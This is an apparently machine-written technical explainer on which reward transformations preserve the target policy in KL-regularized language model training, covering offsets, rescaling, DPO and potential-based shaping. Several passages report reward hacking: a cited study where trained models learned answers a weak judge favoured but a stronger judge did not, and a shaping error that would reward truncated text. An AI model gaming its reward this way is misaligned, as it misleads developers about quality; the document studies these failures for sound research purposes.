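# Which reward transformations preserve intended behavior in KL-regularized language model training

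## The training objective and what it means to preserve behavior

Developers first train a large language model to predict text that people have written. They then adjust it, in a phase called post-training, to give answers that people find useful or that a checker marks correct. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a scoring function gives that answer a number called the reward, and the training program changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scoring function is a reward model, a neural network that developers fit to human judgments about which of two answers is better. For mathematics and code, the scoring function is often a program that checks the result.

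Engineers rarely use the raw reward. They subtract a constant, divide by a standard deviation, cap extreme values, give part of the reward before the answer is finished, or penalize length. Some of these changes preserve the trained model's behavior, while others alter it in unintended ways. Telling them apart requires an exact statement of the training objective.

### From tokens to a scored response

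A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The sampling program draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end token or reaches the token limit. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the action's only effect is to add that token to the text.

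The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x,y₁) × … × π(y_T|x,y₁,…,y_{T−1})

The symbol π stands for a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that gives each available action a probability. Here the policy is the model. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so if each of ten tokens has probability 0.85, the response has probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20. The product includes the end token's probability, because without it the probabilities of responses of all lengths would not sum to one.

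The reward r(x,y) usually applies to the complete response. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that RLHF treats this response as a single action and normally does not discount later rewards. For much of the theory, we can therefore ignore individual tokens and consider only complete responses, each with a probability and a reward. Tokens matter when a reward or loss depends on length.

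### The KL penalty

If the only aim were a high reward, the best policy would put all its probability on whatever scores highest, including text that scores well because of a flaw in the scoring function. The usual remedy is to charge the model for drifting away from a reference policy π_ref, typically the checkpoint from which this stage of training starts. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

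KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy favors responses that the reference policy makes unlikely. For example, if the trained policy always gives one response, and the reference policy gives that response with probability 0.2, the divergence is log 5, or about 1.61. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) includes a proof that the divergence between whole responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token, and that this holds exactly for responses of varying length if the end token counts as a token.

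For one prompt, the training objective is

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where the expectation runs over responses that the policy π generates, and β is a positive number that sets the price of drift. Training averages J over many prompts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

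Most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use the KL penalty, according to Lambert, but many systems that train models to reason with checkable rewards omit it. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model and includes an ablation on a different base model, Ling-2.5-flash-Base. Without the penalty, the probabilities that the training software computed drifted away from those that the text-generating software computed, and the reward crashed. With the penalty, the probabilities stayed close and the reward did not crash. This is one ablation on one model, but it suggests that the penalty can help for reasons unrelated to flawed rewards.

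### The optimum in closed form

The objective J has an exact solution, and the proof takes three lines. Write the expectation as a sum and pull −β to the front:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log [ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ]

The inner denominator is nearly a probability distribution over responses. Its entries are never negative, but they do not sum to one. Dividing by their sum, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), fixes that and defines a new policy:

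π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting it back gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two policies are identical, so the only maximizer is π*, the target policy. Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula for π* this way, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

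The last identity gives the location of the optimum and also, as Zhang (2026) states in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, shows that any policy π falls short of the best achievable J by exactly β times its divergence from the target.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z(x):

π*(y|x) / π*(y′|x) = [π_ref(y|x) / π_ref(y′|x)] × exp( (r(x,y) − r(x,y′)) / β )

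For any two responses to the same prompt, the target policy's odds are the reference policy's odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt therefore leaves the target policy unchanged.

The formula assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses, separately for each prompt, whereas a real network shares its parameters across all prompts. The formula also can only reweight responses that the reference policy already produces. Zhao notes that a response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, and that although language models seldom assign exactly zero, the probability of a particular long sequence can be extremely small.

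### A prompt with three responses

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is correct and takes 10 tokens, B is correct and takes 40, and C is wrong and takes 20. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.5. A reward of 1 therefore multiplies a response's weight by exp(1/0.5) = e² ≈ 7.39.

| Response | Tokens | Reference probability | Reward | Weight before normalizing | Target probability |
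|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.478 | 0.352 |
| B (correct) | 40 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.217 | 0.528 |
| C (wrong) | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.119 |

The weights sum to Z ≈ 4.195. The chance of a correct answer rises from 0.5 to about 0.88 and no further, because at this β a higher chance would increase the divergence penalty more than the reward. The target policy scores J = 0.717, compared with 0.5 for the reference policy. A policy that is always correct, splitting its answers 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B, gets the full reward of 1 but has a divergence penalty of 0.35, so it scores 0.653. Always answering A scores 0.195, which is lower than the score without any training.

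A and B have equal rewards, so their odds stay at two to three, as in the reference policy. The average length still rises from 24 tokens to about 27, because the correct answers average 28 tokens and the wrong one has 20. This happens even though the reward does not depend on length, so longer answers after training are not enough to show that the reward is faulty.

The size of the KL coefficient β matters a good deal. At β = 1 the wrong answer keeps a probability of 0.269, but at β = 0.1 it falls below 0.0001. As β approaches zero, the target approaches 0.4 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for the wrong answer. At β = 0, every mixture of A and B earns a reward of 1, so there is no single target, and the training process determines which mixture the model ends up with. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that, without the KL penalty, the policy collapses onto the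 valid strategies that were most likely at the start. In this example, B would displace A, which is equally correct and much shorter. For the many reasoning systems trained without a KL penalty, a proof that two rewards have the same optimal policies is therefore little help in predicting which model training will produce.

### How training moves the model

Nobody computes the target policy directly, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Training programs instead sample responses from the current model and adjust its parameters θ a little at a time. The standard tool is the policy gradient, which rests on the identity

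∇E[r(x,y)] = E[ r(x,y) ∇log π_θ(y|x) ]

The term ∇log π_θ(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more likely. The program samples a response, multiplies this direction by the reward, and takes a step. It can include the KL penalty by subtracting β log(π_θ/π_ref) from the reward before multiplying.

These estimates are noisy, so most methods subtract a baseline b(x) from the reward. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better a response did than expected. Subtracting the baseline does not bias the estimate, because the average of b(x)∇log π_θ(y|x) is b(x) times the gradient of the total probability, which is zero since the total probability is always one. According to *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), the estimate stays unbiased as long as the baseline depends only on the prompt and on quantities independent of the sampled response.

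A baseline can remove most of the gradient noise for the three responses. In this example, the model has one adjustable score per response, which a softmax converts to probabilities, and it starts at the reference policy, where the KL penalty contributes no gradient. The expected gradient is then +0.10 for A, +0.15 for B and −0.25 for C, whatever the baseline. The variance of a one-sample estimate, summed over the three scores, is 0.335 with no baseline and 0.060 with a baseline of 0.5, the expected reward. According to *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026), the expected reward minimizes the variance under suitable conditions. Those conditions do not quite hold here. The best baseline is about 0.69, which lowers the variance to 0.037, so the expected reward still achieves most of the possible reduction.

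The expected reward isn't known in advance, so methods have to estimate it. One option is a critic, a second network that learns to predict future reward from a partial response. Training a critic alongside the model takes substantial memory and computation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method behind much early RLHF, usually combines a critic with a limit on how far each update can go. For each token, PPO computes the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated the data. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8.

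Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts their average reward, the baseline, from each response's reward. In its standard form, it also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group of four contains A, B, C and C, the average is 0.5 and the raw advantages are +0.5 for the correct answers and −0.5 for the wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation, also 0.5, turns them into +1 and −1. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratios and assigns the same advantage to every token of a response.

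### Three senses of "preserved"

Suppose an engineer replaces the reward r with a transformed reward r′ and wants to know whether this preserves the model's behavior. Zhao distinguishes the objective from the algorithm that approximates its optimum. This distinction raises two questions, and the randomness of real training raises a third.

The weakest claim is that r and r′ have the same target policy. It depends only on the formula for π*, not on sampling, optimizers or training time, so algebra is enough to check it.

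A second claim is that r and r′ produce the same expected gradient, meaning that the average update is the same under both at any point training could reach. When β and the reference policy stay fixed, a shared target guarantees this for the exact objective. Because J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*), two objectives with the same target can differ only in β log Z(x), which has no gradient. But rewards with the same target can produce different expected gradients if the engineer also changes β, or if the training program follows something other than the exact gradient of J. For example, doubling both the rewards and β doubles every gradient but leaves the target unchanged, since the target depends only on r/β.

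A less obvious example is Zhang's method, which fits the model by least squares to the equation β log(π/π_ref) = r − c instead of following the policy gradient. The reference policy in Zhang's version is the model that generated the data. The target policy satisfies the equation only when c = β log Z(x). One form of the loss uses this exact constant, and another uses the constant that best fits the current model, which is easier to estimate. If the model can represent the target policy, both losses reach their minimum there, but their gradients can differ during training. On the three-response example, the gradients agree at the reference policy, but when the model's probabilities are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25, the gradient with the exact constant is about a third larger, so no single adjustment of the learning rate would make the two runs match.

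The most demanding claim is that training with r′ yields the same model after a finite run. Because sampling is random, even two runs with the same reward produce slightly different models, so the claim can only mean that the distribution of outcomes across random seeds is the same. Equal expected gradients do not guarantee that. In the earlier example, suppose each step samples one response and the first draw is C. Without a baseline, the reward of zero produces no update, while a baseline of 0.5 makes the same draw push C's probability down. The average update over all possible draws is the same in both cases, but half of all runs begin with C, and those runs differ from the first step. With small enough steps, and enough of them, the difference should become negligible. But training budgets are finite, and noisier updates can move a model into a state that further training does not easily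 reverse.

The argument that a baseline causes no bias assumes that responses come from the model being updated. Zhang points out that this is usually false in large-scale agent training, because the machines that generate text use an older checkpoint. Their software can also assign different probabilities from the training software, even when the parameters are identical. A transformation that preserves the target policy and, in theory, the expected gradient can therefore still change what the training program does with the data it actually has.

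### When the original reward is wrong

All three senses use the original reward as the standard, which may not match what people want. Zhao calls a reward a scalar modeling device and warns against equating it with human values. Lambert describes the usual symptom, over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality people care about first improves and then declines. Common forms include long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise a reward model's output.

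The KL penalty does not reliably repair such a reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge, a language model that graded its answers without reasoning first, and then had a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, grade the results. The trained models showed similar reward hacking with no KL penalty and with KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. They had learned to give answers that the training judge rated well but the stronger judge did not. A reward transformation that preserved the target policy exactly would also have preserved this reward hacking.

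The three-response example has a milder version of the same problem. A and B both earn 1, so the reward does not distinguish a correct 10-token answer from a correct 40-token one. If users prefer the short answer, a perfectly preserved target policy will still produce the long one in 60 percent of its correct answers.

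## Offsets and rescaling of a whole response's reward

The first check on a changed reward is to subtract the old reward r(x,y) from the new reward r′(x,y) and see whether the difference depends on the response y. If β and the reference policy stay the same, the target policy is unchanged if and only if the difference depends only on the prompt x. This check applies to the total reward for a complete response, so rewards that arrive partway through a response need a further argument.

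### Proof in both directions

Adding a prompt offset f(x) to the reward, so that r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x), doesn't change the target policy. The policy's odds depend on the reward only through differences between responses to the same prompt, so f(x) cancels. In the three-response example, where β is 0.5, adding 3 to every reward multiplies each weight by e⁶ ≈ 403 and raises Z from 4.195 to about 1,692. The target probabilities stay at 0.352, 0.528 and 0.119. The best achievable J rises from 0.717 to 3.717, but the same policy achieves it.

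The converse comes from running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own target policy:

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Now suppose r and r′ have the same target policy. Write this equation for each and subtract. The first terms are identical, so

r′(x,y) − r(x,y) = β log Z′(x) − β log Z(x)

The right-hand side does not contain y, so the two rewards differ by a prompt offset. The argument divides by π_ref(y|x), so it covers only responses to which the reference policy gives positive probability. The rewards can differ in any way on other responses, because the target policy never produces them.

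If the engineer also changes β, the quantity to check is r′/β′ − r/β, by the same algebra. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) extends the harmlessness of offsets to training that rewards entropy, the randomness of the model's output, instead of penalizing drift from a reference policy.

A real network cannot represent every distribution, and this affects the two directions differently. A prompt offset adds the average of f(x) to J whatever the policy is, so it leaves the optimum alone in any family of models. The converse can fail. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study the optimum when β is large enough to keep the model close to its starting point. To a good approximation, adding δ(x,y) to the reward then has no effect exactly when

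E[ δ(x,y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) ] = 0

Prompt offsets always satisfy this condition, but in a small model many other changes do too. In one of their examples, three responses have probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Training can adjust only θ, which starts at zero. With rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and β = 10, the best θ is about −0.053. Raising the third reward from 0 to 1 moves it to about −0.051, and the third response's probability stays at 0.333. An unrestricted model would raise that response's odds against each of the others by about 10 percent. For the exact objective, then, the subtraction test never passes a change that moves the optimum, though it can reject one that doesn't.

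### Scale and β are interchangeable

In optimization without a penalty, multiplying every reward by a positive number c does not change which policies are best. With a KL penalty it does, because c multiplies only one of the two terms:

E[c r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = c × { E[r(x,y)] − (β/c) KL(π‖π_ref) }

The factor outside the braces does not change the maximizer, and the expression inside them is the original objective with β replaced by β/c. Doubling the rewards therefore gives the same target policy as halving β.

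| Change | Rewards for A, B, C | β | Target probabilities for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.352, 0.528, 0.119 |
| Add 3 | 4, 4, 3 | 0.5 | 0.352, 0.528, 0.119 |
| Double | 2, 2, 0 | 0.5 | 0.393, 0.589, 0.018 |
| Double, and double β | 2, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.352, 0.528, 0.119 |

Doubling the reward cuts the chance of a wrong answer from about 12 percent to under 2 percent, while the odds between A and B stay the same.

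The odds between two responses depend exponentially on their reward difference divided by β, so the reward's scale matters most when β is small. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the target is effectively a single solution when β is 0.001. At that value, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The scale of a reward model's raw output can be arbitrary, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. An engineer who copies β from another project but uses a different reward model will therefore probably get a different penalty strength.

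The exchange also makes it possible to change the effective β after training. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove that the target for β/c is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]^c

where π* is the target for β. No reward appears in this expression. Putting c = 2 and the probabilities from the first row of the table into it gives 0.393, 0.589 and 0.018 again. To generate text, the method mixes the two models' scores for each next token, giving weight c to the trained model and 1 − c to the reference model. This is only an approximation, because it normalizes at every token instead of once over whole responses. Even so, Liu and colleagues found that the mixed model behaved very much like one that they retrained at the new β. They also saw the cost of going too far: at c = 10, a chat model's refusal to explain how to make a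 fake credit card began to lose coherence. Running two models doubles the time and memory needed for generation, and *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training a single model to imitate the mixture.

Two training methods with the same target can still produce different results. Some engineers reset the reference policy during training, replacing it with the current model. If each round reaches its optimum, k rounds multiply the original reference probabilities by exp(r/β) k times, which gives the target for β/k. Two rounds at β = 0.5 would produce the third row of the table. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resets with simply lowering β. The reward model's scores matched the predicted equivalence, but the true reward, which the reward model only approximates, was significantly higher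 with resets. The equation for the target cannot explain that difference, so the path of training must have contributed to it.

A larger scale can also push a limited model away from its target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with bigram models, which choose each token based only on the previous one. At β = 0.02, across eight random base models, an average of 99.6 percent of outputs were valid, but the models had collapsed onto a narrow set of them. Their total variation distance from the intended distribution averaged 0.70, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Other bigram models could get within 0.36. The exact target does not collapse in this way, but these models could not represent it.

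### Factors that vary by prompt, and sums of rewards

If the factor c(x) depends on the prompt, each prompt has its own effective β, equal to β/c(x). For example, if two prompts both match the three-response example and we multiply the rewards by 2 on the first and by 0.5 on the second, the chance of a wrong answer is 0.018 on the first and 0.269 on the second. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation is a common source of such factors.

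In a network that shares parameters across prompts, c(x) also changes how much weight each prompt gets in the average objective. The factor outside the braces no longer drops out, because it differs between prompts. When two prompts would move the shared parameters in different directions, one with a factor of 2 gets four times the weight of one with a factor of 0.5. Setting a separate β for each prompt would reproduce the effective penalties but not this weighting.

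Rescaling one part of a combined reward is different from rescaling the whole reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, doubling only the helpfulness score adds a quantity that varies with the response, so no single change in β can undo it. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives a training loss for such sums that uses preference data on one of the scores. If that score has weight w, the loss contains β/w where the single-reward version has β. It also contains a correction for the other scores, which would be unnecessary if the weight acted only through β.

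### What preference data leave undetermined

To fit a reward model to human choices between two responses to the same prompt, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

The predicted probability that people prefer A to C is σ(1) ≈ 0.73 whether their rewards are 1 and 0 or 4 and 3. A prompt offset cancels from every comparison, so preference data cannot reveal it. A score of 4 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore no evidence that the first prompt received the better response. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) observe in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models trained on labels for individual responses, such as whether a response is toxic, do not have this problem.

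Preference data can determine scale in principle. Doubling the rewards raises the predicted probability that A beats C from 0.73 to 0.88, and enough repeated comparisons would show which is closer to the true rate. This works only if people sometimes disagree. If A wins every time, the fit keeps improving as the gap between the two rewards grows, and the details of the reward model's training determine how large the gap becomes.

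Because σ is strictly increasing, two rewards that predict the same probability for every pair must have the same differences, so they can differ only by a prompt offset. Two rewards share a target policy at a fixed β exactly when they differ in this way. Preference data therefore leave only the prompt offset undetermined, and this offset does not affect the target policy.

Engineers often choose a specific offset anyway to keep training stable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes subtracting the current model's average reward on the prompt. The training program has to treat that average as a constant. If it also differentiated the average, it would be maximizing an expected reward that is zero for every policy, so the reward would not affect training.

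Another option, used by Eisenstein and colleagues, is to penalize the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair when training the reward model. With one pair per prompt, the penalty only selects an offset, turning rewards of 1 and 0 into 0.5 and −0.5. When pairs overlap, the penalty can also shrink the differences between rewards, which changes the target. For the comparisons A–C, B–C and A–B, it shrinks them slightly because all three sums are zero only if every reward is zero.

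### DPO's equivalence classes

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, takes advantage of this ambiguity. It trains the language model on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The derivation takes the equation that expresses a reward through its target policy and substitutes it into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses have the same β log Z(x), which nobody could compute, and it cancels. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

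−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The paper calls two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. This relation sorts all possible rewards into classes, and the paper proves three main results about them:

- Lemma 1: rewards in the same class predict the same preferences. This holds for Bradley-Terry comparisons and for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends them to rankings of several responses.
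- Lemma 2: rewards in the same class have the same target policy.
- Theorem 1: if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, every class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π.

Subtracting β log Z(x) from any member of the class gives that reward. In the three-response example, subtracting 0.717 leaves 0.283 for A and B and −0.717 for C. A further proposition shows that each class has only one such reward. A second one would differ from it by some f(x), which would multiply all the policy's probabilities by exp(f(x)/β). Both sets of probabilities must sum to one, so f(x) has to be zero.

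DPO fixes the offset by requiring the model's probabilities to sum to one. It cannot recover the offset of the reward behind people's choices, but rewards that differ only in their offset have the same target policy.

Later criticisms of DPO concern other assumptions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO matches RLHF only when the target policy makes the preferred response the more probable one. This condition fails in the three-response example at β = 2, where the target gives the wrong answer C a probability of 0.38 and the correct answer A only 0.25, because C started out much more probable. But Z(x) cancels regardless of which response is more probable. With an unrestricted model and unlimited Bradley-Terry data, DPO would still reach this target, so the objection is better aimed at the target itself.

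The equivalence does fail in the case Gopalan and colleagues raise. A limited model may not be able to express any reward in the right class, and DPO then produces an approximation that depends on which pairs appear most often in the data. In their one-parameter example, the second response is best, but if most comparisons are between the first and third, DPO makes the first response more likely and lowers the average reward.

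### When an offset stops being harmless

Unlike a prompt offset, an amount that varies with the response changes the target, sometimes intentionally. GX-Chen and colleagues want the model to spread its probability evenly over all good answers, so they raise the reward of good answers that the reference policy makes unlikely. In the three-response example, A needs a bonus of β log(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.203 to become as probable as B. The target probabilities are then 0.449 for A, 0.449 for B and 0.101 for C. The change can also be accidental. A constant added at every token looks uniform in the code, but it adds four times as much to the reward of a 40-token response as to that of a 10-token response.

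A true prompt offset also becomes harmful if a nonlinear function follows it. Suppose the training program caps rewards at 2. The original rewards of 1, 1 and 0 pass through unchanged. If another reward model fits the preference data equally well but scores everything 3 points higher, its outputs of 4, 4 and 3 all become 2. The rewards then no longer distinguish right from wrong, and the target policy is the reference policy. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) show in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that any nonlinear transformation is sensitive to the offset, which preference data don't determine. They therefore subtract the reward of a chosen reference response before applying their log-sigmoid transformation.

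*RLPR* (2025) describes a method that uses both steps. It starts with the probability that the model assigns to a known correct answer after reasoning about the question. The method subtracts the probability the model assigns without reasoning, then clips the result to lie between 0 and 1. The subtraction is a prompt offset, so it does not change the target policy, but the clipping can. For example, if the probability without reasoning is 0.4, responses scoring 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 get rewards of 0.5, 0 and 0, so the clipping erases the difference between the last two. The paper reports that the two steps together stabilize training.

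Combining several reward models by taking the minimum or median of their scores can introduce the same problem. Eisenstein and colleagues call these statistics meaningless when each model has its own arbitrary offset. Suppose one model scores A at 1 and C at 0, and another scores A at 0 and C at 1. The minimum is 0 for both responses, which is suitably cautious given the disagreement. Adding 3 to the second model's scores changes none of its predictions about preferences, but the minimum becomes 1 for A and 0 for C, so the second model no longer affects the result. Averaging the scores is safe, because the average of several prompt offsets is another prompt offset.

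## Intermediate rewards and potential-based shaping

A reward given only at the end of a response is a single number for what may be thousands of tokens. Engineers often add smaller rewards along the way, such as one for each reasoning step that a checker approves, to indicate which parts of the response helped. Both this practice, called reward shaping, and its best-known failure predate language models.

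The lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step toward the goal gives a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If each step away from the goal also carries a penalty of 3, the round trip gives −2, as it did without the bonuses.

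### The theorem and its proof for text

The lecture takes its title from a paper by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who generalized this repair. Suppose an action moves the learner from state s to state s′, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ. Choose any function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state. Adding

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. In the bicycle example, γ is 1 and Φ rises by 3 with each step toward the goal.

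The paper also proves a converse, that no other additive reward for moving between states preserves the optimal policies in every environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) cautions that other additions can still be harmless in a particular environment.

For text, the state s_t is the prompt plus the first t tokens, so s₀ is the prompt x and s_T is the finished response, including its end token. RLHF normally uses no discount, so γ = 1. The shaping rewards for a whole response then add up to

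[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

When the shaping terms are summed over a response, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If Φ is zero for every finished response, the sum is −Φ(x). This depends only on the prompt, so the target policy does not change.

Suppose a response has four tokens, including the end token, and the potential is an estimate of the chance that the final answer will be correct. The answer is correct and earns a reward of 1.

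| Token | Potential before | Potential after | Shaping reward | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 (end) | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Sum | | | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A wrong response to the same prompt might have potentials of 0.5, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 and 0. Its shaping rewards are −0.1, +0.3, −0.5 and −0.2, which also sum to −0.5. The total rewards are therefore 0.5 for the correct response and −0.5 for the wrong one, so the gap between them is still 1. More tokens would not change the gap, because their potentials would cancel too.

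Conversely, under a KL penalty, any added per-token rewards that leave a language model's target policy unchanged at a fixed β are potential-based shaping with a zero end potential. By the subtraction test, these rewards must sum to the same amount f(x) for every response to a prompt x. Each partial response has only one history, so we can define its potential as the sum of the added rewards so far, minus f(x). The change in potential at each token is then the added reward, and a finished response has potential f(x) − f(x) = 0. In practice, engineers can check that added rewards preserve the target policy without finding a potential, by confirming that the rewards have the same sum for every response to the same prompt.

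### Why a KL penalty allows fewer changes

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward changes preserve which kinds of policy. Their Theorem 3.2 covers ordinary optimal policies, which maximize reward with no penalty. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the original exactly when some function Ψ satisfies

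E[R₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality only for the actions that were optimal before. Ψ(s) is the most that the learner can earn from s under the new reward. The condition requires the other actions to fall short but does not restrict by how much, so it allows a wide class of changes.

In the three-response example, changing the rewards for A, B and C from 1, 1 and 0 to 1, 1 and 0.99 satisfies the condition. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policies are still all mixtures of the two correct answers. But with a penalty at β = 0.5, the change raises the target probability of the wrong answer from 0.119 to 0.495.

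Theorem 3.3 covers policies that maximize reward plus an entropy bonus. At a fixed bonus strength, the only reward changes that preserve such a policy are potential-based shaping, redistribution over successor states, and combinations of the two. Redistribution moves reward between the states that can follow an action while keeping the average reward for that action the same.

Redistribution changes nothing for text, because appending a token to a partial response produces exactly one new partial response. It matters for a model that uses tools whose results are random. If a search tool works half the time, a reward of 2 for each success and 0 for each failure is equivalent to a reward of 1 for every search. If the success rate rises to 90 percent, the two are no longer equivalent, because the first reward averages 1.8 per search while the second is still 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more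 generally that two rewards that are equivalent in one environment can differ arbitrarily wherever another environment behaves differently.

The result also holds with a KL penalty, which *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) splits into an entropy bonus and an extra reward of β log π_ref for each token. The extra reward is the same whichever reward the engineer chooses, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other, and Theorem 3.3 gives the same answer as before. The theorem assumes endless episodes with γ below 1, but the direct proof above covers finite responses without a discount. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also shows that, for a discounted objective with a KL penalty, rewards that share an optimum can differ only by a potential term.

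### When the potentials do not cancel

The most likely mistake when shaping rewards for text is leaving a nonzero potential at the end of a response. Klassen's bicycle has only one goal, so the goal's potential adds the same amount to every successful ride. In text, every finished response is a separate end state. A network that estimates the chance of a correct answer will usually give a finished response a score near 1 if it is correct and near 0 if it is wrong. Keeping those scores as the final potentials adds them to the reward. If the estimates are perfect, this doubles the reward, apart from an offset that depends only on the prompt, so it has the same effect as halving β. If they are imperfect, their errors are also added to the reward, and the model could learn to exploit them.

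*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the potential of an end state can change which choice is best. Suppose one end state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential zero, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the learner chooses the end state with the lower original reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

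The program has to keep the shaping reward for the last step and set the final potential to zero. Grześ had suggested in earlier work that this reward be omitted, but that does not solve the problem, because the sum of shaping rewards then ends at the potential just before the last step. In the four-token example, the shaping rewards would add 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 to the correct response and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 to the wrong one, so the gap in total reward would grow from 1 to 1.7.

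A length cutoff needs the same treatment. Grześ points out that any state in which a program stops an episode counts as an end state. Suppose the token limit interrupts a response whose potential is 0.6 when the prompt's potential is 0.5. The response earns nothing for correctness, but its shaping rewards sum to +0.1, whereas those of a finished response sum to −0.5. At β = 0.5, this difference of 0.6 multiplies the probability of the interrupted response relative to any finished response by e^1.2, or about 3.3, so the model would learn to write promising text until it ran out of tokens.

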